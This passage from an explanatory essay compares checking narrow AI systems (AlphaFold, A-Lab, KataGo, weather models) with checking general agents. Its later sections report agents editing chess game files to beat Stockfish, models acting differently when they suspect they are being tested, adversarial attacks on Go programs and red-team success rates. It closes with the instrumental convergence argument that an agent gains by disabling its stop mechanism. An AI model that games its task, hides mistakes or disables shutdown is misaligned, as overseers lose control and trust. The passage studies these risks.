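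AlphaFold 3 did best at predicting where a small molecule binds to a protein, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Researchers in the field count any error under 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist choosing which compound to make next, and suggest a threshold of 1 Å. About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions fail that test. Even when people can compare a prediction with an exact measurement, they have to decide how large an error makes it wrong.

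毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several tasks in the 2026 round of an international protein structure prediction competition, including single proteins and protein complexes. The team's program runs several predictors side by side, estimates the quality of each candidate and submits the best. This works only if a program can assess a predicted structure before anyone has measured the real one.

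### AlphaFold's estimate of its own errors

Most people who download a structure from the AlphaFold database have no experiment to compare it with. They rely on AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 for each residue.

AlphaFold's pLDDT score is a prediction (hence the "p") of another score, the local distance difference test or LDDT, which can be calculated only once the true structure is known. A residue's LDDT is based on its distances to neighbours within 15 Å in the measured structure. It is the percentage of those distances that the predicted structure reproduces, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If a residue has 20 neighbours, and the predicted structure gets 10 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å, its LDDT is the average of 50, 70, 90 and 100, which is 77.5. During training, a separate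 part of AlphaFold's network learned to predict this number. When a protein's structure has not been measured, LDDT can't be calculated, so users have only the predicted value.

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested the guesses on 10,215 recently measured protein chains that AlphaFold had not been trained on, with about 2.8 million residues. The line that best fitted the results was

actual LDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

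On average, a residue given a confidence of 90 scored about 89 for accuracy, and one given 50 scored about 50. Forecasters look for the same kind of calibration in a chance of rain. For individual residues, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, so the confidence score accounts for roughly half of the variation in accuracy. The score is far more useful than assuming average accuracy for every residue, but a particular residue can still be much more or less accurate than its score suggests.

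Low confidence is also informative, because AlphaFold tends to give low scores to disordered residues, which have no fixed shape. In one benchmark, its confidence score, pLDDT, was lower for a randomly chosen disordered residue than for a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time. This made pLDDT competitive with programs built to detect disorder. AlphaFold scored 58% of all residues in human proteins above 70, the level at which the backbone is generally correct, and 36% above 90.

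Outside programs have struggled to rate AlphaFold's predictions more accurately than AlphaFold's own scores do. In the 2024 CASP round, groups had to pick the most accurate of about 8,000 predicted structures for each protein. Picking by AlphaFold 2's own scores typically gave a structure about 0.02 worse than the best available on LDDT, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The best independent methods typically picked one about 0.05 worse.

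In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaFold's predictions more strictly than earlier studies had. X-ray crystallography yields a map of how densely electrons fill each part of a crystal, and researchers then build a model of the protein to fit the map. Earlier tests compared AlphaFold's predictions with published models of this kind, so a disagreement could have come from an error in the published model. Terwilliger's team instead calculated 102 maps from the crystal data without using the published models. On average, the published models still had a correlation of 0.86 with these maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions.

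The team also measured how far each residue was from its position in the published model, and sorted the results by AlphaFold's confidence. For comparison, the last row shows how much two measured structures of the same protein differ when the molecules are packed differently in the crystals.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median distance | More than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
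| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two measured structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

One in ten residues predicted with very high confidence was more than 2 Å out of place. Some of that is real flexibility rather than error, since measured structures of the same protein also differ by more than 2 Å for one residue in twenty. Biologists also can't assume that predictions are more accurate for the parts they care about. Of the 733 residues that papers about these proteins singled out for discussion, 7% had a predicted side chain that clearly contradicted the map, the same rate as for residues in general.

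These figures are consistent with the calibration result, as Terwilliger and colleagues say. This is in large part because pLDDT concerns only a residue's neighbourhood. If AlphaFold predicts two halves of a protein perfectly but sets them at the wrong angle, nearly every residue has the right neighbours and should get a high score, even though half the protein is in the wrong place. The team found this pattern, with distances between nearby atoms off by about 0.1 Å and distances between far-apart atoms off by about 0.7 Å. A user who takes a score of 95 to mean "this atom is in the right place" is overinterpreting it. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate of how distant parts are arranged.

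The sample was also unusual in that AlphaFold was very confident about 86% of its residues, compared with 36% across human proteins. Few residues were low-confidence, so the bottom rows of the table are less certain than the top one.

In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) checked all 23,393 human predictions in the database, nearly all of which lack a full experimental structure. In addition to AlphaFold's confidence score, they gave each residue a score based on how crowded its surroundings are. A long, curved helix standing alone in space, for example, can have ordinary local geometry but is physically implausible as a whole. In 15.8% of the predictions, at least a tenth of the residues had high AlphaFold confidence but were implausible by the new score. In 2.1%, at least half did. Most of the disputed regions were long, bent helices, and three standard quality checks failed to pick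 out such misfolded structures.

The 15.8% is a rate of disagreement between two programs, and nobody knows how often the second one is right. Some of its training examples of bad structure came from the same predictions for human proteins, chosen by a rule that flags bent helices, so it was likely to find more of them. Sarti and Cazals call for tests on newly solved structures. They also have some laboratory evidence, from 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disordered regions. Among the proteins with one unusual type of packing, AlphaFold had given a definite structure to as many as 80% of the disordered residues, mostly as long helices.

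### An automated laboratory and its new materials

A physical measurement doesn't always settle whether an output is wrong. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, in which AI planned experiments and robots carried them out. The team reported that A-Lab, working alone for 17 days, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted. Within a few months, according to Chemistry World, a published critique had concluded that it had made no new materials.

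A-Lab took its targets from a database of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then shone X-rays through the resulting powder. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so the pattern can be used to identify the crystal. Software compared the pattern with the one expected from the predicted structure to determine whether the attempt had worked, and adjusted the recipe if it hadn't.

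Different crystals can have almost the same X-ray pattern. For example, if magnesium and nickel atoms share a set of positions in a crystal, they might alternate regularly, or each position might hold one or the other at random. The databases list ordered structures because random mixtures are hard to calculate, but in many real compounds the atoms are mixed. Order usually adds a few extra peaks to the X-ray pattern, but these can be too faint to see.

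In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 36 cases in which A-Lab claimed that the target made up more than half of the sample, and found at least one serious error in 35 of them. In 24 cases, there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version of the compound was already known. In 18, the fit to the X-ray pattern was too poor to support a conclusion. One supposed discovery, made of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, closely matched a compound reported in the 1980s.

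Leeman and colleagues trace many of these errors to faulty testing. The software looked for signs that the target was present but did not seriously test whether known compounds would explain the pattern just as well. Their own re-analysis relied on data copied from published graphs, which is a weakness, and they did not present their fits as definitive.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led A-Lab with Yan Zeng, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, but conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples", according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. (XRD is X-ray diffraction, and refinement is the fitting of a structure to the pattern.)

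In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, which removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand and confirmed 36, with four inconclusive, so the amended result is 36 of 57 targets. Outside reviewers checked the re-analysis. The correction also explained that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

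One side counts 36 successes and the other counts no discoveries, partly because they define success differently. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note that the correction accepts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. Their own standard was stricter: a compound had to form the predicted ordered structure and be absent from earlier literature. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds, and three clearly met this standard. A fourth formed an ordered structure that no one had reported, but it was not the predicted one, and a 1974 paper had already listed its composition.

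That low rate partly reflects the choice of targets, many of which came from combinations of elements with no known compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier project that kept to one well-understood chemical family and succeeded 15 times out of 16. They had used the databases to screen known compounds out of their own targets, but a later search of the literature showed that three of their products were already known.

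A-Lab had a narrow task and made real measurements, but its errors still took more than two years to sort out. The important difference from CASP is that A-Lab's own software graded its results. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic research, recommends that such laboratories add independent tests other than X-ray diffraction, and count attempted, reported and confirmed materials separately.

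### Tasks with no answer key

A program can check some of the work that general-purpose agents do, such as formal proofs, but much of the rest has no reference answer to check against. The last row below shows a typical example of the long, open-ended tasks that companies now give to agents.

| Output | Source of ground truth | Delay | Main cost | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | The rules | None | Almost nothing | Any computer |
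| Formal proof | The rules of logic | Usually short | Experts' time to read the definitions | A program, then experts |
| Weather forecast | Observations | Length of the forecast | Instruments that run anyway | Weather services and outsiders |
| Protein structure | Laboratory measurement | Months | Laboratory work | Independent assessors |
| New material | X-ray patterns and past literature | Days to measure, sometimes years to agree | Expert analysis | Often the discoverers |
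| Research plan | Expert opinion or eventual results | Hours for an opinion, perhaps years for results | Experts' time | People or another AI model |

The results of a project often don't show whether its research plan was good. A project may fail because the plan was bad or because the researchers carried it out badly, and nobody runs the rejected plan alongside it for comparison. Developers would like to use another model to judge plans because it is fast and cheap, but then someone has to check whether that model judges them well.

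*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research by asking models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, and the paper estimates that people would agree 77% of the time. The labels are opinions, and the 77% estimate reflects the fact that informed people differ on them.

The 60% score is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would match the experts on at least 55 of them (60%) about 4% of the time, and when several models take the test, it is more likely that at least one will score this well by luck. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance is probably noise, but the rerun gives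 no sign that models are getting better at this kind of judgment as they get better at mathematics or programming.

A model that can't tell good research from bad can't supply a useful reward for training other models to do research. People would have to judge the research instead, which is slow and expensive. This seems a more serious obstacle than any AlphaFold's developers faced, since they had many thousands of measured structures to train it on and a contest in which to test it.

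General agents may also be unreliable at judging their own outputs, even on a task where AlphaFold's confidence score is reliable. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents on predicting protein structures. According to an AI-written summary posted with the paper, the agents did reasonably well with access to databases but were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. AlphaFold's confidence score came from training on a very large number of cases with known answers, and nobody has an equivalent collection for business strategies.

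### Correct outputs and good behaviour

All the checks so far test whether an output is correct, not whether the system behaved well in producing it. The second question hardly arises for a narrow predictor. AlphaFold only takes in a sequence and returns coordinates and confidence scores, so someone who checks the coordinates has checked nearly everything it did.

Even the strictest proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, not how the agent behaved while producing it. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it delivers a result. Suppose a company asks an agent to prove a theorem, and the agent breaks into another firm's computers to get more processing power. The proof checker Lean will correctly accept the proof if it is valid. An agent can also follow every instruction honestly and still get the answer wrong.

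To answer the second question, people can read the record of what the agent did. AISI did this in the cheating study described earlier, using a language model to read the records. People can also stage a situation before release, such as a chance to hide a mistake, and see what the agent does. A staged test is informative only if the agent would act the same way in ordinary use.

That assumption is getting harder to defend because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of a recent Anthropic model. In nearly every case, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved better because of it, since it might have behaved the same way without suspecting a test.

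Suppose, for example, that an agent hides 10% of its mistakes when it thinks a situation is real and none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of staged cases but only 10% of ordinary ones, it will hide 1% of its mistakes in testing and 9% in ordinary use. The testers' figure is too low because the agent is more suspicious in staged cases. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, the figure would be accurate, whatever its reasons for behaving well.

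A weather model like GraphCast doesn't behave differently when it is being scored, because the snapshots it takes as input contain no sign of whether anyone will compare the forecast with the weather. Forecasters can therefore treat a year of daily scores as a fair sample of the model's behaviour that year. Testers of general agents can try to get closer to a fair sample by making staged cases more realistic, or by studying records of ordinary use, though serious misbehaviour may be rare and hard to find in those records.

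## Does a high test score mean the system can be trusted on new cases?

A year of daily scores fairly measures how well a weather model did that year, but the next year may bring a heatwave hotter than any on record. The same problem arises when a chemist gives a protein predictor an unusual molecule, or when an opponent with a strange style plays a Go program.

### Averages, shifts and worst cases

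*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it meets in use. Suppose a program predicts how drug molecules bind to proteins. It is right for 95% of the molecules that resemble its training data and for 30% of the others. If nine in ten of the molecules in a test are familiar, the program scores

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

A company that works on unusual molecules might have the opposite mixture, and would get

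0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5%

Both scores are correct, and the program hasn't changed. The company was misled only if it assumed the test contained the same mixture of molecules as its own work.

Both of these scores are averages, and a rare fault barely changes an average. They therefore reveal little about a system's worst case, which is its performance on the input it handles worst. A Go program that blunders in one position out of a million and makes about 100 moves in a game would blunder in roughly one game out of 10,000 against ordinary opponents. But an opponent who knows how to steer the game towards such a position could win nearly every time.

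Researchers can measure worst cases exactly in small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (doing better than people or strong programs) from perfect play (choosing an optimal move in every legal position). It uses Connect Four and Chomp, a game of taking bites from a chocolate bar with one poisoned square, because exact solutions exist for both. An AlphaZero-style program can win most of its games in either and still make a move that gives up a winning position. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can check them all. Researchers have to search for positions where a program plays badly, and there may be more than they find.

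### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had trained by playing against itself. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. To look ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

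The first attacker won 99.9% of its games by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But it worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, and the team could block it with a simple rule about passing. With that rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

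The team then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule. In those games KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer.

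When KataGo lost to the attacker, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs.

A person can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

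In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two extra stones. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin lost the first game and won the last by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The last game was mostly a quiet contest over territory, so it doesn't look like a repeat of the ring trick. The best human needed a head start to win a short match in ordinary play, while someone who knew the ring trick could beat KataGo even after giving it a far larger head start.

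### Three attempts at a repair

A beginner can learn to watch for rings in a few minutes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether superhuman Go programs could also learn to resist attacks, by training new attackers against each of three defences.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with rings of stones, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but the attacker could beat them after further training. The researchers attacking KataGo also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

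In a more thorough version, the team alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every earlier attacker but not the newest one. As a check, the team trained another attacker that had played no part in the nine rounds, and it also found a way to use rings.

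The remaining defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, one that fails on large rings. Tseng's team trained a Go program on a transformer, which can compare distant points on the board directly. With enough search, it played at about the level of top professionals, but it had the same weakness.

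| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, independent attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, independent attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
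| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The independent attacker almost never won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. At that setting, the original attacker had beaten the undefended program 97% of the time. Attackers also took more computing power to train, and across the nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. But the independent attacker still needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target.

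Tseng and colleagues found that defending KataGo against any fixed attack was easy, but that the network didn't learn the general idea. A human player sees the same problem in a ring with a small group inside it and a ring with a large one, but a network trained on one could still lose to the other. The researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause. If both sides share a blind spot, neither exploits it, so the training games contain little that would correct it.

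KataGo's developers have since released their own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from a company that uses KataGo to analyse people's games, reports that these networks play much better at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. These are improvements in average play. The earlier transformer lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, so switching to transformers is no reason in itself to think the weakness has gone.

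### Molecules that should no longer fit

Researchers needed a program to search for weak spots in KataGo, a Go-playing AI. But chemists can devise hard cases for a protein predictor by hand, because they know what should happen when they change a molecule.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four co-folding models, which predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The main test used CDK2, a human protein, and ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in a pocket of CDK2 help hold it in place. All four models placed ATP correctly in the natural protein, and AlphaFold 3's prediction was only 0.2 Å off.

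The team then tested three separate changes to the eleven residues that touch ATP. The first replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which left nothing to hold the ATP. The second replaced them with bulky phenylalanine, which filled the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and chemistry. All four models still put ATP in the pocket after the first and third changes. After the second, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted the ATP somewhat, but the other two left it entirely inside. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

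Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the team used physics simulations to estimate how they would behave. ATP stayed in place 61% of the time in the natural protein, 42% after the glycine change and never after the other two changes. The glycine test is therefore weak evidence against the models, since ATP may well still bind, while the other two tests are much stronger evidence.

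CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. But three of the four models behaved the same way on MEK1, a protein that was not in the data, and the fourth never found the right position even for the natural version. The team also made the three kinds of change to 285 known complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Where AlphaFold 3 had predicted the position correctly for the natural protein, it kept that position more than half the time after each kind of change. High confidence scores were little help in detecting these errors. Among complexes with a confidence above 80, 42% to 52% kept the original position, compared with 78% when the protein was unaltered.

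The models did respond to some changes in the small molecule. Glucose binds to one enzyme through hydrogen bonds, and adding methyl groups to it blocks these bonds one by one. In the simulations, glucose stayed bound 91% of the time with no methyl groups, 81% with one, 6% with two and never with more. As methyl groups were added, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the molecule out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site throughout. Chai-1 moved it out after a single methyl group. Masters and colleagues count that as the expected response, but according to their own simulations, the molecule should usually have stayed in place.

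They offer a simple explanation for why the predictions persist. Before a co-folding model runs, a program searches databases for related proteins and adds them to the input alongside the protein's sequence. Changing eleven residues hardly affects that search, so the model receives nearly the same information as before.

Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, point to another cause. Structure predictors often train only on molecules that bind, because those are the ones whose joint structures laboratories measure. A confidence score then indicates how good the predicted position is if the two molecules bind, but has little to do with whether they bind. This partly explains the models' errors, but the errors remain a problem for people who use the models to choose among newly designed proteins. When researchers tested such designs in the laboratory,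 many that had passed a common threshold for predicted binding did not bind. Designers also look for proteins unlike any that exist, so distribution shift is a normal part of their work.

### Does similarity to the training data explain the errors?

If co-folding models mostly recall what they have seen, they should do worse on complexes that are less like their training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 complexes released after the training data of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model called Protenix ended. For each one they searched the training data for the closest match, using this score:

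similarity = share of the pocket in common × overlap between the two molecules' positions

If an old complex shares 80% of the pocket and its molecule overlaps with the new one by 50%, the similarity is 40%. A high similarity score requires a similar molecule in a similar position in a similar pocket.

All four models were more accurate on complexes that were more similar to their training data. Each model predicted the pocket's shape well in at least 90% of cases, but the models had difficulty placing a molecule in a new way inside a familiar pocket. They did better on molecules that occur in many different proteins, which suggests that wider training data would help.

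More data of the usual kind may not make a system more reliable on new cases. Boltz-2 had nearly two more years of training data than Boltz-1, with over 25,000 more structures. This made more of the test cases familiar, but Boltz-2 was no better on the unfamiliar ones. Another version of Boltz used simple physical rules to steer its predictions away from impossible arrangements of atoms. This removed most of those errors, but the version's accuracy still depended on how similar a case was to its training data.

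A large test on a single protein gives a more favourable result. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with 489 previously unpublished structures, measured by the same team, of candidate drugs bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å of the measured position, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. A conventional docking program, which fits molecules into a fixed protein structure using approximate physics, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully correlated with how closely a molecule resembled those in its training data.

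The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem because Kim and colleagues compared the molecules' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared their positions in the pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that chemical comparisons miss many close matches. Up to 326 Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoff, and a chemically new molecule may have bound to Mac1 in much the same way as a known one. The Mac1 test was therefore a good test on new molecules but a poor one on a new protein.

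AlphaFold 3 also failed on rarer cases in the Mac1 results. A loop of the protein sometimes swings about 8 Å to make room for a molecule, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which this happened. For another change of shape, it correctly predicted 4 of 19 cases and predicted 8 that hadn't happened. It still placed the molecules accurately, so a chemist who looked only at a molecule's position could miss the error in the protein around it.

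Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz on 253 complexes from GPCR families that were absent from its training data. GPCRs are a large group of cell-surface receptors and common drug targets. Boltz predicted the receptors' general shape well, but its top-ranked prediction put the drug within 2.5 Å of the right place in only 37% of cases. It often placed drugs that bind at unusual sites in the receptor's usual pocket.

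Zhang's team found no clear trend between accuracy and similarity to the training data, which seems to contradict the larger benchmark. But most of Boltz-2's improvement came from 73 complexes that were in its training data, and the difference on the other 180 was not significant. Very high confidence was a useful sign here, since more than 75% of predictions with a score above 0.95 were correct. Physics-based programs corrected 45 of 84 predictions in which Boltz had found roughly the right pocket but misplaced the drug. Some of the team work at Schrödinger, which sells the physics software recommended in the paper, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

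AlphaFold 3's accuracy on drug binding depends on the protein, the molecule and whether the protein has to change shape, so a user can't infer from these tests that it is "70% accurate" overall. Similarity to past cases is only a rough guide to which predictions will fail.

### Storms without precedent

The weather produces events that are missing from a model's training data, even though no one is searching for the model's weak spots. GraphCast, for instance, learned from 39 years of weather. An event that a given place experiences once in 500 years has about a 7.5% chance of appearing in that place's record (1 − (499/500)³⁹).

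Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created such gaps in the training data. They trained several copies of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, including one on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and one on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. They then tested both on category 5 storms from later years. The copy trained without the stronger storms could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately, but it was about as good as the full version on global weather overall, so the usual average score would not have revealed the gap.

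The model could transfer some knowledge between regions. When the team removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean region, the model trained on that data had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, presumably because it had seen similar ones elsewhere. So a storm that is unprecedented in one region may be less of a problem than one stronger than anything in the global record.

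*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues (2025), compares forecasts of real heat, cold and wind records. ECMWF's physics model had smaller errors than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

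If forecasts are scored only on days when a record fell, a model that predicted a record every day would do well. The study therefore also measured how often the models predicted records, and the learned models predicted too few. Training on squared error smooths forecasts, which may be part of the reason. A physics model also makes errors, but it doesn't need past examples of record storms because the equations of motion apply to them as much as to ordinary ones.

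These studies used first-generation models, and newer ones may do better. A forecaster choosing between models would still want separate scores for extreme events, because the models with the best average scores on ordinary days were not the best on record-breaking days.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

General-purpose models also combine high average skill with gross errors that an opponent can trigger. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The newest of the three was the least robust, so a developer can't assume an old version's test results hold for a new one. As with Go, these figures are minimums, because a better attacker might succeed more often.

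Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else. The program is far better than any human, its opponent can only place stones or pass, and a stronger defence doesn't conflict with playing well. If researchers can't remove a known weakness in Go, they should expect more difficulty with a model that accepts any text. This argument is reasonable as a prediction of what ordinary training will achieve, but weaker as a prediction of how often deployed systems will fail. The Go attackers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for repeated attacks, block the user and update the model. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that change while an attacker is still learning.

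The parallel also covers only failures of competence. When KataGo lost its ring of stones, it was choosing moves that its network wrongly rated as winning. AlphaFold 3 put ATP in a blocked pocket because it had learned an unreliable pattern. Neither case is evidence about what a more general system would pursue. A system that had learned the wrong goal could pursue it skillfully and estimate its chances of success accurately. Testing for wrong goals requires different experiments from the ones that exposed KataGo's weakness, because an agent can be hard to trick and still use its abilities against its operators' wishes.

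## Why do narrow systems keep to their task when some general agents do not?

Suppose a fault in training gave a chess engine some aim other than winning. The engine could lose games on purpose but do little else, because it can only produce legal chess moves. An agent with the same fault and access to a computer could do much more.

### From output to action

Stockfish and AlphaFold stay within bounds because their outputs have no effect until a person or another program uses them. Stockfish returns a move, which another program plays on the board, and AlphaFold returns coordinates and confidence scores, which sit in a file until someone uses them. A small number of possible outputs can't be the reason, since AlphaFold could return more different lists of coordinates than there are positions in Go.

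A language model's text output also does nothing until developers connect the model to a program that treats the text as commands. The program runs a command and returns the result as more text, and the model writes the next command. One command can delete a folder, open an account on a website or change the test that decides whether the agent has succeeded. An agent can repeat this loop thousands of times, and each step can give it more access. For example, a password it finds in one file may let it log in to another computer.

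The systems also differ in what they can represent. Stockfish's input describes pieces and squares, not the computer that runs the engine or the person using it. A language model is trained on text about computers, companies, passwords, AI models and the ways people test them. To act outside its task, an agent needs both this knowledge and a connection that lets its outputs affect other systems. Connecting Stockfish to the internet would achieve nothing, because a chess move isn't a command to any other computer. A language model that could reply only with legal chess moves couldn't change a file, even if its training text covered files in detail.

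The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the extreme example of a program that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" when shown a photograph. However intelligent the model inside is, the program can't do anything else, because its engineer gave it no way to. This restricts only what the program does directly. If the two answers were "tumour" and "no tumour", doctors would act on them, and a wrong answer could kill someone.

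### Two ways to win at chess

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language-model agents the same goal as a chess engine by telling them to beat Stockfish from a losing position. Some of the agents altered the game instead of playing it, as Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) reported in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*.

The agents that did this unprompted ran on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they act. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a later paper that discusses the study, names OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, and DeepSeek R1. These models edited the game's files in a substantial fraction of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after the researchers told them that normal play would not succeed.

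Stockfish receives the position as input and can change it only by moving a piece. In a lost position, it plays the best move it can find and loses to a good enough opponent. The agents could use the computer that stored the position as a file, so they could also change the position by editing that file.

GPT-4o had the same access to the files before and after the hint, but its behaviour changed, so access wasn't enough by itself. The hint may have made it look for other methods, or it may have sounded like permission, since someone who asks for a win and adds that normal play won't work seems to want something else. The researchers also set up a direct conflict between winning and playing honestly, so their results don't indicate how often an agent would meet such a conflict in ordinary work.

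*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same tendency in newer models from all the leading AI companies, and found that using rewards to train models to reason made it substantially more common. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from specific tricks that training had rewarded, and how much from a general style of reasoning that leads models to find new ones.

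### Aims that help with almost any other aim

A much broader argument, known as *instrumental convergence*, predicts that capable agents will tend to protect themselves and gather resources even if nobody gives them those aims. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interrupts it, and a 20% chance that its operators will stop it first. Its overall chance of success is

0.8 × 90% = 72%

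If the agent could disable the stop mechanism without any risk, its chance of success would rise to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is to prove a theorem or to sell shoes. Money, computing power and passwords can also raise the chance of success. The agent doesn't need to fear being switched off or value power for its own sake, because staying on and having power matter to it only as means of finishing the task.

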